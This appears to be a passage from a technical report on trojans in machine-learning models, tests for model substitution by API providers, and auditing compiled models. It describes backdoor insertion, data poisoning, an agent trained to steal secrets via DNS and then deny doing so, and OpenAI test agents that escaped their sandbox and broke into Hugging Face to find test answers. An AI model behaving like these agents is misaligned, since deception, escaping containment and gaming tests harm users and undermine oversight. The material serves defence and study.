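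Those checks are weak evidence that the trojan is undetectable. The researchers also ran them on two clean models and found nothing, which shows only that the checks don't raise false alarms, though the researchers took it as a test of sensitivity. A cruder trojan that the checks ought to catch would have been a better control. The models may also be too small for the underlying problem to be hard, as Collins and colleagues acknowledge. A random wrong key changed about 49% of answers, so an attacker who could query this particular model would hardly need the trojan.

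### Removing a trojan without finding it

An undetectable trojan may still be removable. *Oblivious Defense in ML Models* (Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues, 2024) compares this to washing your hands, which gets rid of germs you can't see. The defender ignores the model's answer to the suspicious input and works out the correct answer from the model's answers to other, random inputs.

Suppose the true rule is 2x + 1 and a trojan makes the model answer 100 when x = 5. The defender queries the model at x = 1 and x = 3, gets 3 and 7, and extends the straight line to x = 5, which gives 11. The attacker can corrupt the answers to only a small share of inputs without spoiling the model's accuracy, so random queries will mostly return correct answers. Repeating the process with new points and taking the median corrects for the occasional wrong one.

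The method requires no access to the weights and no assumptions about how the trainer built the trojan. It needs a model that is accurate on average, which a customer can check, and the true rule relating inputs to outputs must be of a known, simple kind. The researchers proved that the method works for rules close to linear functions, for polynomials, and for some functions of yes-or-no inputs, including shallow decision trees. Even then it can be imprecise. In the basic linear version, the guarantee allows the model's small errors to grow by a factor of 20 times the number of inputs, or about 61,000 for 3,072 inputs.

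No known rule of this sort connects the label of one road-sign photograph to the labels of random others, so the city can't use the method. It could instead average the classifier's answers over slightly altered copies of each photograph, which the 2022 paper also analyses. That works if the alterations are larger than the change the trigger makes. A malicious trainer who expects this defence can use a bigger trigger or corrupt the answers to all the nearby photographs.

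### Writing a trojan into the weights by hand

All the BadNets trojans came from poisoned training examples, and many defences look for traces of them. In *Handcrafted Backdoors in Deep Neural Networks* (2022), Hong, Carlini and Kurakin instead inserted backdoors by directly editing the weights of trained models.

They first switched off neurons one at a time to find those the model didn't need. From these, they picked the ones that reacted most differently to pictures with and without the trigger, and increased the weights leading into them until the two reactions barely overlapped. Then they connected these neurons strongly to the label they wanted. They also set a guard bias, as DcL-BD does, so that ordinary pictures produced almost no signal in these neurons. Training adjusts weights in proportion to the signal passing through them, so later fine-tuning on clean pictures would barely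 change the edited weights.

The attack success rate was at least 96% on every model, and accuracy fell by at most about three points. After five passes of fine-tuning on clean data, the success rate was still between 88% and 100%. The attacker needs 50 to 250 pictures similar to the original training data, but not the data itself. Editing took a few minutes for the small networks and an hour for the largest.

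Hong and colleagues argue from this that no detector will ever catch every trojan. They compare a network from an untrusted trainer to a compiled program from an untrusted contractor. Nobody expects a tool to find every backdoor in the program, and a network has millions or billions of numbers that an attacker can set at will. An attacker who knows the detector can also adjust the edits until it no longer flags them. They would therefore ask the trainer for a cryptographic proof of having followed the agreed procedure, rather than ask the customer to find a trojan in an arbitrary network. They concede that nobody could do this efficiently for neural networks at the time, partly because training on graphics cards isn't exactly repeatable.

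The analogy with software doesn't prove that detectors must fail, but it is persuasive about a trainer who can keep editing and retesting in private. A proof of training would stop that trainer, because the agreed procedure would not produce hand-edited weights. The proof would help less when the customer is also paying for expertise and has no procedure to prescribe. It also wouldn't protect against data that someone else has poisoned, since a trainer can follow the procedure perfectly with that data.

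### How few poisoned documents are enough

For language models, that last problem is larger than researchers had assumed. Earlier experiments assumed the attacker controlled a fixed share of the training text, such as 0.1%, which is an enormous amount of text for a large model. Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) instead tested a fixed number of documents in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*.

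Researchers trained 72 models from scratch, with 600 million to 13 billion weights, and mixed 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents into the training text. Each poisoned document began with normal text, followed by a trigger phrase and then gibberish. The attack failed with 100 documents, but with 250, models of every size learned to produce gibberish after the trigger. It worked almost equally well on the largest models, even though they were trained on more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest.

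The 250 documents contained about 420,000 tokens. For the largest model, which read 260 billion, that is

420,000 / 260,000,000,000 ≈ 0.00016%

At the older figure of 0.1%, an attacker would have needed about 155,000 documents of the same length.

The researchers found the same pattern in fine-tuning. They trained Llama 3.1 8B to answer harmful requests only when a trigger followed the request. For a given number of poisoned examples, raising the amount of clean data from 1,000 to 100,000 examples hardly changed the attack's success rate. The results were similar for GPT-3.5 Turbo, which they fine-tuned through OpenAI's public service.

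Gibberish is about the simplest behaviour to teach, so an attacker may need more documents to teach a useful one. Souly and colleagues also didn't test whether the trojan survives the later training that turns a raw language model into an assistant. Further training on clean text slowly weakened a related trojan that made a model switch from English to German. Still, the result means that an outsider with a few hundred web pages, or a contractor who writes fine-tuning examples, might plant a trojan that an honest company then delivers.

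### An agent trained to steal

Most of these trojans make the model give a wrong answer. A model that works as an agent can also take actions, which gives an attacker more to gain. In *Model-as-a-Trojan*, Haryati and Zychlinski (2026) fine-tuned an open language model with 8 billion weights to steal a secret from the computer it works on.

The trigger is the first turn of any conversation in which the model can run commands. The model issues a command that reads a secret, such as an access key, and sends it to the attacker, then answers the user's question as if nothing had happened. The secret is sent inside DNS lookups, which many sandboxes allow even when they block everything else. The harmful behaviour is entirely in the weights, so safetensors offers no protection and a file scanner has no malicious code to find. Training took about three hours on one Apple computer.

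The model behaved as designed in all 45 test configurations. It issued the command in 25 of them. In the other 20, the theft was impossible and the design called for silence or a quiet failure, so the 45 results aren't an attack success rate. The researchers scored the 25 by watching what the model did, although the abstract says that server records prove every claimed theft. They recovered the secret from server records in separate tests. In one of these, a firewall blocked everything except name lookups, and the theft succeeded with five of six formats for requesting tools.

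The model ran commands in all 20 trials in which it was told not to. In ten trials, the researchers asked it afterwards what it had run, and it never admitted the theft. Without access to commands, it did nothing unusual, so a buyer who tested it as an ordinary chatbot would find nothing wrong. It also completed all 12 small tasks it was given, one more than the original model.

The victim supplies the trigger by using this model as intended, so the attacker doesn't have to wait for a chance to show it a sticker or a phrase.

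The evidence comes from one model in a laboratory, with a fake secret stored under a name the attacker knew in advance. The model always issued the same command, which a monitor could learn to recognise. The theft failed when the researchers allowed lookups only of approved names. An agent without access to secrets could not steal them. In a similar attack that Haryati and Zychlinski describe, a program that inspected each command before it ran caught every tested case and raised false alarms on 1.73% of harmless commands. Both researchers work for JFrog, but they report the failures as well as the successes.

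### Who would do it?

The dishonest loan-model company and the malicious trainers in the other papers are hypothetical, so any estimate of who might attack in practice has to start from who has access and a motive.

A large provider has the most access but probably the least motive to plant a trojan. It could lose most of its customers if one were proven, and several employees would have to keep the secret. If it wanted to exploit a customer, it could more easily misuse the data it already holds. The 2022 theorem weakens this deterrent, since a provider that expects never to be caught is less worried about losing customers, but the theorem's strongest form covers models that few customers buy. The deterrent also fails if a government orders the provider to attack a particular customer.

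A single employee has much less to lose than the company and could gain personally, for instance by selling loan approvals. Handcrafting makes this easier, because an employee with no role in training could alter the finished weights in an hour if nobody else had to approve the change.

An intruder who takes over such an employee's account gets the same access. The attack on LiteLLM in October 2026 worked this way, although that intruder was after credentials. Intruders can also replace a model on its way to the customer. When Gu and colleagues examined a public collection of models, 20 of the 27 description pages they checked had no checksum. They also found that Keras, a popular library, had a bug that made it accept files with the wrong checksum. Gu and colleagues reported the bug, but a customer who skips the check today could still accept a replaced model.

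Subcontractors are easy to overlook because the customer may not know they exist. Experiments by Souly and colleagues suggest that a firm that supplies fine-tuning examples may be able to plant a Trojan without ever touching the weights. They mention infiltrated contractors as a possible route and note that researchers have studied its feasibility less than that of poisoning web pages.

Anonymous uploaders risk almost nothing, because three hours of training costs little and a banned account is easy to replace. People have already uploaded malicious models to Hugging Face, though the cases from November 2026 used ordinary malware and chat templates, not trained trojans. This group seems the most likely to try planting a trojan and the easiest to avoid, since a customer can choose a publisher with a reputation to protect.

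When a city buys its classifier from a large provider, a trojan is more likely to come from an insider, an intruder or a poisoned batch of data than from a decision by the company. The city should ask who can change the weights after training, whether a second person has to approve those changes, and who supplied the training examples. An honest provider would also be a victim of such an attack, so it has its own reasons to want good answers to these questions.

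## Models used through a provider's interface

A city that rents a classifier never gets the model file, which it could test, fine-tune and compile if it had paid someone to train the classifier instead. Its program sends a photograph to the provider's application programming interface (API), and the provider's machines send back a label such as "stop sign". *Auditor-Assisted Summary-Channel Verification for Hosted LLM Identity Substitution* (2026) notes that users of hosted language models typically see only a fixed interface. They can't control sampling or read internal logs, and have to check the service after the fact.

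### What hosting changes

The provider can quantise the model, recompile it, move it to another graphics card or send some requests to a different model, and the interface will look the same. Cai, Shi and colleagues (2025), in *Are You Getting What You Pay For?*, point out that a provider may do this to increase profit, since smaller and quantised models cost less to run, or because it is short of capacity. The customer can't be sure of testing the version that will run, because the provider may change it after the test. The provider could also activate a quantisation trojan by accident and serve the malicious version to every customer.

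Renting a model also removes some risks. The customer loads no model file, so malware inside one can't run on the customer's computers. Inserting a trojan by flipping bits usually requires knowing the model's weights, which are harder to learn if the provider keeps them secret. The provider can also fix a flaw once for all its customers and employ people to watch for intruders. Few cities would employ such staff to protect one road-sign classifier.

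### Resellers and routing services

*Real Money, Fake Models* (Zhang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) examines resellers, which it calls shadow APIs. They sell access to models from companies such as OpenAI and Google without documenting where they send the requests. They often operate in countries where those companies don't offer access. The researchers found 17 shadow APIs used in 187 academic papers. Individuals who gave no clear identity ran 15 of them.

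The researchers tested eight models from each of three resellers with LLMmap, a program that sends a model fixed questions and compares the answers with those of known models. In 11 of the 24 tests (46%), the answers matched a different model from the one advertised. Two resellers' "GPT-5" most resembled GLM-4-9B, a small open model, and the third reseller's "GPT-4o-mini" resembled Qwen2.5-7B.

Zhang and colleagues say such a match supports substitution but doesn't prove it. In a trial with known models, LLMmap wrongly flagged honest services 3% of the time. At that rate, 24 honest services would produce about 0.7 false alarms, so chance is unlikely to explain all 11. But four of the 11 matched a larger or newer model than the customer had ordered, such as GPT-5 instead of GPT-5-mini. A reseller trying to save money is unlikely to do that, so LLMmap may be confusing some closely related models.

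The largest loss of quality occurred in services that LLMmap had identified as the right model, so checking the model's identity alone would not have revealed the problem. Gemini 2.5 Flash answered 83.82% of a set of medical exam questions correctly through Google's own service, but only about 37% through each of the three resellers. Each reseller's answers agreed with Google's on almost exactly the same share of questions (49.57% to 49.65%). This suggests a common cause, perhaps a shared supplier or a setting that cuts the model's reasoning short, but Zhang and colleagues could not establish one.

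Routing services such as OpenRouter are more open and name the hosts that receive each request, but hosts can still provide different products under the same model name without anyone lying. *API-TAIL* (2026), a study from TokenRhythm Technologies, classified 36 services that offered one of two open models through OpenRouter. Ten of them used weights of about 4 bits, stated in their documentation that they add their own instructions to the prompt, or ignored the customer's temperature setting, which controls how randomly the model picks its words.

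An earlier study, *Model Equality Testing* by Gao, Liang and Guestrin (2024), found that 11 of 31 services offering Meta's Llama models gave answers that differed statistically from those of the published weights. Cai and colleagues caution that ordinary differences in serving software can also cause this.

### Flaws in inference servers

Customers of a hosted model usually share its server, so one flaw can expose them all. Large models run on several processors, and the server program has to pass data between them. Several server programs did this with the messaging library ZeroMQ and packed the data with pickle, the format that can run code when loaded. Anyone who could reach the connection could therefore send a malicious pickle and take control of the server. This attack, unlike one that uses a malicious model file, didn't require persuading anyone to download anything.

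Oligo Security named this pattern ShadowMQ. The Hacker News (2025) reports that it began with a flaw in Meta's Llama software and spread as developers reused code. The table shows when four projects fixed it.

| Software | Fixed | Change |
|---|---|---|
| Meta's Llama Stack | October 2024 | Replaced pickle with JSON, a plain data format |
| vLLM | May 2025 | Made a newer, safe engine the default |
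| Nvidia's TensorRT-LLM | May 2025 | Added a check that each message comes from a trusted sender |
| Modular Max Server | June 2025 | Replaced pickle with another data format |

Microsoft's research server, Sarathi-Serve, was still vulnerable when Oligo published its findings. Oligo also found thousands of ZeroMQ connections open to the internet, but many kinds of program use ZeroMQ, so this isn't a count of vulnerable AI servers.

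In August 2025 another security company, Wiz, described a chain of flaws in Nvidia's Triton Inference Server (unrelated to the Triton compiler). An outsider without a login could use the chain to take over the server, steal models and alter their answers. Such an intruder could also patch the weights in memory, as Costales and colleagues did, to put a trojan into the model for every customer at once.

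These cases show the value of central patching. A provider that updates vLLM protects all its customers, while organisations that run their own copies each have to notice the warning and install the update.

### Stealing another user's answer

Graphics cards work most efficiently on many requests at once, so a server groups requests from different users into a batch. The model should process each request separately. Küchler, Petrov and colleagues (2025), in *Architectural Backdoors for Within-Batch Data Stealing and Model Inference Manipulation*, showed how a few extra operations in the computation graph can break this separation.

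Their attacker alters the graph before the provider loads it, for example by tampering with an ONNX file, and later uses the service as an ordinary customer. To activate the trojan, the attacker starts a prompt with a secret phrase. The added operations sum the first few values in the model's cache for each request and compare the total with a stored number that the attacker calculated from the phrase. If they match, the model copies data between the attacker's place in the batch and another customer's. As in HiddenLayer's attack on Phi-3, the cache keeps the trojan active for the whole answer.

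| Attack | What happens |
|---|---|
| Get | The attacker receives another user's answer, and that user notices nothing |
| Set | Another user receives an answer that the attacker controls |
| Steer | The model pushes another user's answer in a chosen direction, such as refusal |

The first two attacks work every time the trigger fires, but they don't reveal the other user's question. Steering can reveal it by making the model repeat the question before answering, though this doesn't always succeed. The attacker generally can't choose who else is in the batch, so this method is better suited to collecting many people's data than to targeting a particular person. It is also more obviously profitable than most trojans. The attacker needs only an account and a model that other people use for confidential work, not physical objects such as a stop sign or camera.

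Küchler and colleagues also built a checker that traces data through the graph and tries to prove that nothing from one user's request can reach another user's answer. It looks for the leak rather than the trigger, so hiding the trigger better doesn't help the attacker. According to Childress and colleagues, defences that compare a suspicious graph with a clean one often fail against trojans of this type, whose parts are spread through the model. But the checker's proof covers only the graph, and Küchler and colleagues assume that the compiler adds nothing. A compiler like ImpNet's could therefore insert the same trojan after the check.

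The checker found accidental leaks in more than 200 models on Hugging Face. The cause was dynamic quantisation, which sets the rounding step while the model runs. If the step depends on the largest number in the whole batch, one user's request affects how the model rounds another's. Suppose the largest number is 12.7, so the step is 12.7 / 127 = 0.1 and a value of 0.32 is rounded to 0.3. If a stranger's request raises the largest number to 25.4, the step doubles to 0.2 and the same value is rounded to 0.4. A leak like this reveals very little about the stranger, but it can change the user's answer.

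### The intrusion at Hugging Face

In July 2026, intruders spent several days inside Hugging Face's production systems. The site automatically processes datasets that users upload. The intruders uploaded datasets that made this process leak secrets from the server and then run their code. According to Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), they then collected credentials and moved through several internal systems over a weekend.

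The intruders were AI agents that OpenAI was testing. They had escaped from their isolated test environment and were looking for the answers to a hacking test. OpenAI states in its technical report that the agents ran code on 41 of Hugging Face's production workers, gained full control of at least one machine and downloaded four private code repositories.

Neither company found that the agents had changed a stored model. In its first disclosure, Hugging Face reported no evidence of tampering with public models and said its published software packages were clean. Its later timeline, quoted in Schneier on Security's *More on the OpenAI Agent’s Attack on Hugging Face* (2026), says the agents accessed five customer datasets connected with the test and affected no other customer-facing models, datasets or packages. The agents came closest to altering Hugging Face's own software on 13 July, when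 they modified a private source repository and opened a draft proposal to merge the change. OpenAI reports that the change was never merged or released.

This evidence comes from the two companies involved, although both brought in outside specialists. Hugging Face reconstructed about 17,600 actions, but only from the logs it could recover. The result is also more believable because the agents were trying to pass a test, and changing somebody's model would not have helped them do that.

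According to OpenAI's report, the agents found credentials belonging to 14 Hugging Face users in a public dataset and confirmed that the accounts had write access. An intruder with a different goal could have used those credentials to replace the models in the users' accounts without breaking into Hugging Face. People who had downloaded a model earlier could discover the replacement by comparing checksums, but a customer who only sends requests to a hosted model has no file to compare.

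Hugging Face closed the routes the agents had used, rebuilt the affected machines and replaced credentials, so its users didn't have to repair the servers themselves. It also changed its alerts so that serious ones reach staff within minutes on any day of the week.

### Testing the answers

A customer who suspects a substitution can compare the provider's answers with those of a trusted copy. For a language model with public weights, the test in *Model Equality Testing* works as follows:

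1. Choose prompts and send them to the provider.
2. Run the same prompts, with the same settings, on a trusted copy of the advertised model.
3. Calculate how much the two sets of answers differ, for example by counting how often they have the same token in the same position.
4. Shuffle the answers between the two sets many times and recalculate the difference each time. If the real difference is larger than 95% of the shuffled ones, the sets probably came from different models or settings.

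The prompts should look like normal requests and not come from a published test. Cai and colleagues warn that a dishonest provider can recognise well-known test questions and send only those to the genuine model.

Cai and colleagues found that such tests often miss small changes. When an 8-bit version answered 20% of the requests, model equality testing detected it only about 5% of the time, which is the false-alarm rate the test allows. Programs trained to distinguish a model's writing from its quantised version's were right 48.7% to 51.65% of the time, no better than guessing. Asking a model its name usually revealed its family but not its size or precision, and a hidden instruction could make it give another name.

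*API-TAIL* describes a more sensitive test. The tester runs the advertised model over each answer and measures how surprising the model finds each token, then calculates

z = (total surprise − expected surprise) / standard deviation

If a genuine answer of this length would have a total surprise of about 30, with a standard deviation of 5.5, an answer that scores 50 has z = 20 / 5.5 ≈ 3.6. The test counts answers with z above 3, after adjusting the assumed temperature for the whole set. It makes this adjustment because an honest provider's settings tend to shift all the answers together, while a substitute model produces individual outliers. The test raises an alarm if the count is higher than the genuine model would normally produce under any of 16 to 19 legitimate settings.

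The table shows how often this test detected a provider that sent 10% of requests to another model, using 200 requests.

| Advertised model | Substitute | Answers up to 30 tokens | Answers up to 400 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.8-27B | Qwen3.6-27B, host A | 33% | 69% |
| Qwen3.8-27B | Qwen3.6-27B, developer's own host | 42% | 0% |
| Qwen3.8-27B | DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | 100% | 100% |
| Gemma-4-31B | Gemma-4-26B-A4B | 89% | 100% |

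An audit cost less than $0.16 in API charges and took a few minutes on a graphics card, and the false alarm rate was at most 6.9% for any ordinary honest host. But detection varied between the two hosts in the first two rows, which ran the same substitute model. With longer answers, the test usually caught the substitution on one host but never on the other, even with 400 requests. The way a host runs a model can therefore affect the test's result as much as which model it runs.

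Tests for swapped models can also raise false alarms. *Which Model Is Actually Serving You?* (2026) describes a test that, with 80 samples, flagged 78% of complete swaps and only 8% of small temperature changes. It also flagged 61% of cases in which the same model had switched between minimum and high reasoning effort. A customer who gets an alarm should ask about the settings before accusing anyone of fraud.

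### How many requests it takes

If a provider sends 10% of requests to another model at random, a customer who makes n requests has a 1 − 0.9ⁿ chance of reaching that model at least once. For 29 requests, the chance is about 95%, but the customer may not recognise the other model's responses.

Suppose that a test flags half of the substitute's answers and 1% of the genuine model's. An honest provider would have 1% of its answers flagged, and the dishonest one

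0.1 × 50% + 0.9 × 1% = 5.9%

| Requests | Raise an alarm at | Chance of accusing an honest provider | Chance of catching the dishonest one |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 4 flagged answers | 1.8% | 85% |
| 200 | 6 flagged answers | 1.6% | 98% |

If the provider substituted only 1% of requests, the flagged share would be 1.49% instead of 5.9%. The customer would then need about 5,500 requests to detect the substitution 95% of the time with a false-alarm rate of 5%. A provider that substitutes less often is therefore much harder to catch, though it also saves less money.

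These tests miss a trojan with a rare trigger for the same reason that a test on held-back photographs does. If one in a million ordinary requests contained the trigger, 200 test requests would have a 0.02% chance of including it.

Comparing the hosted model's answers with those of an exact copy of the advertised model may not reveal a trojan, even when a request contains the trigger. If the advertised model contains the trojan, so does the copy, and both will give the attacker's answer.

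### Running the request again

Some providers return the probabilities that the model gave to its chosen tokens and a few alternatives. A customer with a trusted copy of the model can compare these with the copy's probabilities. Cai and colleagues consider this the strongest software check, able to reveal even quantisation, but it requires the provider to return the probabilities. In March 2025, OpenAI and DeepSeek returned up to 20 per token, while Anthropic and Amazon's Bedrock service returned none. The customer also can't make a trusted copy if the weights are secret.

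Rerunning a request and comparing the answers is not a reliable way to check a hosted model, even at temperature zero, where the model always picks the most probable token and its output should not vary. Cai and colleagues sent 100 prompts to several providers and ran the same open models themselves, and the outputs never matched exactly.

Rounding explains much of this. The rounding error depends on the order in which numbers are added, and that order depends on the size of the batch, which varies with how many other people are using the server at that moment. If rounding changes which of two almost equally probable tokens the model chooses, the rest of the answer may differ too, because the model chooses each token based on the ones before it.

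In *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (2025), Horace He and colleagues at Thinking Machines Lab asked a large model the same question 1,000 times at temperature zero and got 80 different answers, all identical for the first 102 tokens. They then rewrote the kernels, the routines for individual operations, so that each request's sums run in the same order whatever the batch size. With the new kernels, all 1,000 answers were identical. In a speed test on a smaller model, the new kernels increased the run time from 26 to 42 seconds.

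Deterministic kernels allow exact comparison of answers, but the checker needs the same weights, software and type of graphics card as the provider. Tolerance-based verification is less strict because it accepts small differences. In *TOPLOC* (2025), the provider stores a compact record of the largest intermediate values, using 258 bytes for every 32 tokens, and the checker recalculates those values to compare them with the record. Recalculating them is much faster than generating the answer again, because the checker already has all the tokens and can process them together.

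*DiFR* (Karvonen and colleagues, 2025) also handles answers that involve random choices. The provider and the checker use the same random seed, so they should choose nearly all the same tokens, and the method scores the remaining disagreements. In tests, about 300 tokens were enough to tell a 4-bit version of a model from the original almost perfectly.

Rerunning every request would take too much computation, so a checker would rerun a random sample. If a provider swapped the model on 1,000 of 10,000 requests and the checker reran one request in 100, the chance of missing every swap would be 0.99¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 0.004%. But if the provider manipulated a single loan application, the checker would have only a 1% chance of rerunning it. Spot checks are therefore much better at catching a provider that swaps models to cut costs than one that targets a particular person.

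### Confidential computing and attestation

With confidential computing, the customer doesn't have to rerun anything but has to trust the chip maker. The processor sets up a protected area and encrypts its memory, so the owner of the machine shouldn't be able to read or alter what is inside. The customer then checks the service in four steps:

1. The chip calculates a checksum of the software in the protected area. That software does the same for the model's weights.
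2. The chip signs a statement containing the result, using a key that traces back to the manufacturer. This is the attestation.
3. The customer checks the signature and compares the checksums with the expected ones.
4. The customer sends the request in encrypted form, so that only the protected area can read it.

The attestation guarantees that particular software and weights are running, provided that the chip and its keys are sound. The customer also needs to know which checksums to expect. If the model is secret, the customer can learn little from the checksum alone, but can use it to check that the model is the same one as yesterday or the one that an independent auditor tested.

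Cai and colleagues measured the cost with a language model of 8 billion weights on one Nvidia H100 graphics card.

| | Without protection | With protection |
|---|---|---|
| Wait for the first token, one request | 65 ms | 71 ms |
| Wait for the first token, 64 requests at once | 68 ms | 79 ms |
| Tokens per second, one request | 117 | 99 |
| Tokens per second, 64 requests at once | 971 | 943 |

A busy provider would lose about 3% of its output, which seems acceptable. These figures cover one small model on one card, and a provider that spreads a model over several cards must also protect the traffic between them.

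In 2025 researchers broke this protection on several current processors with three attacks, called Battering RAM, WireTap and TEE.fail. Each places a small circuit board between the processor and its memory chips. WireTap and TEE.fail work because the processor always encrypts the same data at the same address in the same way, so an attacker who records the encrypted traffic can recognise repeated values and work out secret keys from them. Battering RAM needed about $50 of equipment and worked on older DDR4 memory. TEE.fail cost less than $1,000 and worked on DDR5, which newer servers use.

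TEE.fail extracted the keys that Intel machines use for attestation. A provider with such a key could run any model on an unprotected machine and still send customers a valid signature. The paper also showed that the attack undermines attestation for Nvidia's graphics cards, which rely on the main processor's protection.

Intel and AMD do not promise that these features will stop physical attacks. This leaves a gap for customers, because the provider has physical access to the machine. Attestation still makes it harder for an intruder to swap the model over the network, and a dishonest provider would have to tamper with its own servers, where employees might notice.

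### Zero-knowledge proofs

A zero-knowledge proof lets a customer verify that an answer came from a particular model without trusting the provider's hardware. The provider first publishes a commitment, a short code that fixes the weights without revealing them. With each answer, it sends a proof that those weights, applied to the customer's input, produce that output. The customer can check the proof without seeing the weights. A provider that used another model could not feasibly produce a valid proof.

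This is practical only because checking a calculation can be much easier than doing it. Suppose that a provider multiplies two tables of numbers, A and B, and claims that the result is C. The customer picks a random column of numbers, r, and checks whether

A × (B × r) = C × r

If C is wrong, the two sides will almost certainly differ. For 4,096 by 4,096 tables, the full multiplication takes about 69 billion steps and the check about 50 million. Proof systems combine related shortcuts with cryptography that hides the weights.

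Producing the proof takes the most computation. Cai and colleagues call the overhead for large language models substantial. *zkLLM* (2024) took up to 15 minutes to prove one run of a model with 13 billion weights. *zkPyTorch* (2025) needed about 150 seconds per token for a version of Llama 3, so a 200-token answer would take more than eight hours. The same system needed only 2.2 seconds for a standard image classifier, so the city could plausibly get proofs for its road-sign classifier, at least for photographs that don't need an immediate answer.

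These proof systems calculate with whole numbers, so the provider usually has to convert the model first. This conversion is a form of quantisation, so it could trigger a trojan designed to activate when a model is quantised. An auditor would need to test the converted model, because the proof covers that version.

Neither attestation nor a zero-knowledge proof shows that the model is safe. If the supplier trained the classifier to read a stop sign with a sticker as "speed limit", the protected server will return "speed limit" with a valid signature. A proof of that answer will also be valid, because the committed weights produce it. Both methods do tie each answer to one fixed model, so if an auditor later finds the trojan, the customer can work out which of its answers came from that model.

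## Inspecting a model artefact for trojans

An auditor who has the model file can read the code, examine the weights and run as many tests as time allows, while a customer of a hosted model can only send it requests. But if the city received its road-sign classifier as an ahead-of-time compiled library, the auditor has only machine code and must first work out what network it contains.

### Recovering a network from machine code

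Liu and colleagues built a decompiler called BTD for this job. Two compilers can turn the same convolution into very different machine code, but the arithmetic stays the same. BTD uses this to recover the network:

1. **Operations.** A small neural network reads the instructions in each function and labels it as a convolution, an addition and so on. A function can have several labels, because compilers merge operations. If it gets none, BTD assumes that it does housekeeping, such as managing memory.
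2. **Connections.** BTD runs the program on any input of the right format and records which memory addresses each function reads and writes. If one function reads what another has written, the two are connected.
3. **Dimensions and weights.** BTD records the instructions that a function executes, discards those that don't affect its output, and works through the rest with symbols instead of numbers. This is called symbolic execution, and it produces a formula for the output.

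For a small convolution, the formula might be

output = x₀w₁ + x₄w₂ + x₁₂w₃ + x₁₆w₄

where each x is an input number, labelled by its distance in bytes from the start of the input. Each number takes up four bytes, so the function reads two neighbouring numbers, skips one, and reads two more. The filter is therefore 2 by 2. The second pair starts 12 bytes after the first, so each row of the input has 12 / 4 = 3 numbers. Once BTD knows these dimensions, it can copy the weights from memory and put them in the right order.

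Liu and colleagues tested BTD on 65 executables, which took about 60 hours. It recovered 59 correctly, and they say an experienced user could quickly fix three of the other six. In their introduction, they report recovering over 100 million weights from VGG, a large image classifier, with an error rate below 0.1% for TVM and no errors for Glow, another compiler. In their detailed results, they list wrong weights only for ResNet-18, where BTD misread about 73,000 of 11.7 million because TVM had rearranged them for speed.

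Li, Meng and colleagues (2025) later reported in *NeuroDeX* that about 58% of BTD's training data for TVM, and 18% for Glow, also appeared in its test data. When they removed the overlap and retrained BTD, it labelled 55% to 80% of functions correctly on average, depending on the compiler and version, down from close to 100%. BTD still recovered the networks once someone had corrected the labels, but the corrections take an expert's time.

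The researchers' own decompiler, NeuroDeX, uses a general language model to identify the operation each function performs from its code. It labelled 99.2% of TVM functions and 97.6% of Glow functions correctly. They tested it on 96 executables, including some for ARM processors, which most phones use. After they fixed the remaining errors, the recovered copies of all 88 networks without quantisation gave the right answers. The recovered copies of the eight quantised networks chose the same label as the original only 72% of the time on average.

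### Would a decompiler expose a hidden branch?

Neither team tested its decompiler on an executable with a trojan, so whether decompiling would reveal one has to be inferred from how the tools and attacks work. DeepPayload's branch should be visible in the recovered graph as a second path from the photograph to the scores, ending in a selector that combines two possible answers. An ordinary road-sign classifier does not need such a selector. The auditor would still have to recognise it, which most reviewers failed to do in the user study that Childress and colleagues cite.

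ImpNet's branch is harder to identify because its trigger detector tests numbers for exact equality, which ordinary image classifiers rarely do. BTD was trained on such classifiers and chooses from 30 kinds of operation for TVM and 14 for Glow. It might give the detector the wrong label or none, and then treat it as housekeeping. An auditor could catch this by using the record of memory addresses to look for any supposed housekeeping function that reads the photograph and passes a result towards the scores, since real housekeeping does not need to do that.

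Both decompilers also rely on a single input to run all of the network's code. That works for DeepPayload and ImpNet, which calculate both answers every time. But HiddenLayer's altered YOLO model used a real "if" operation, and a compiled version might skip the malicious part unless the trigger is present. The recovered network would then lack that branch, yet it would probably pass the check that Liu and colleagues used, which compares the answers of the recovered and original networks on 100 pictures. An auditor could avoid this mistake by listing the functions that never ran and reading them separately.

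Obfuscation would hinder both tools, as their developers acknowledge. Mainstream compilers don't offer it for neural networks, but researchers are working on it, as in *Protecting Floating-Point Computation for DNN Binaries with MBA Obfuscation* (2026). A supplier may have an honest reason to obfuscate its code, since a decompiler also helps competitors copy a model. The auditor can't tell that supplier from one hiding a trojan, so a buyer who needs an audit should ask for unobfuscated code.

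For graphics cards, TVM produces a library that describes the network in detail and a separate program that runs on the card. The graph is therefore easier to obtain than on an ordinary processor, but the functions that run on the card are harder to read. Manufacturers publish only part of what a decompiler needs to know about their chips, and Liu and colleagues considered the tools for tracing such programs immature. The graph could look clean even if one of these functions contained a trojan.

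Decompiling a model recovers its weights for other tests but doesn't directly reveal a trojan in them. The DcL-BD trojan appears only after compilation. Output from the decompiler BTD is usually rebuilt in PyTorch, and the trojan would be dormant again in eager execution. The auditor would need to recompile the recovered network with the original compiler and settings before testing it.

### Looking for traces in the weights

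Goldwasser and colleagues proved that no efficient test can find every trojan in the weights, but many real trojans may still leave traces. *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights* (2026) looks for these traces in the changes that fine-tuning makes to a language model. Its test compares these changes with those in clean fine-tuned models and flags the model if its largest deviation exceeds any found in a separate set of clean models.

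The test detected every trojan in 50 suspect models. At first it also flagged two of six clean models, because their developers had fine-tuned them at a quarter of the usual learning rate. After the researchers adjusted for the overall size of the changes, it flagged none of the six. That is encouraging, but six models are too few to show that the false-alarm rate is low. A test with a true false-alarm rate of 39% would still have a 5% chance of flagging none of them.

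The method also needs clean models for comparison. A buyer of a fine-tuned public model can often get them, but the city has none if the supplier trained its classifier from scratch.

### Neural Cleanse and STRIP

Two detectors from 2019 are still common points of comparison for image classifiers. Neural Cleanse tries to reconstruct the trigger. For each label, it looks for the smallest patch that makes the model give that label to almost any picture:

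altered picture = (1 − m) × picture + m × pattern

The mask, m, is 0 where the picture stays as it is and 1 where the pattern replaces it. The search adjusts the mask and the pattern together to produce the chosen label while keeping the mask small. It usually takes a large patch to make a clean classifier read every photograph as "speed limit", but if a classifier has a trojan for that label, a patch similar to the trigger is enough.

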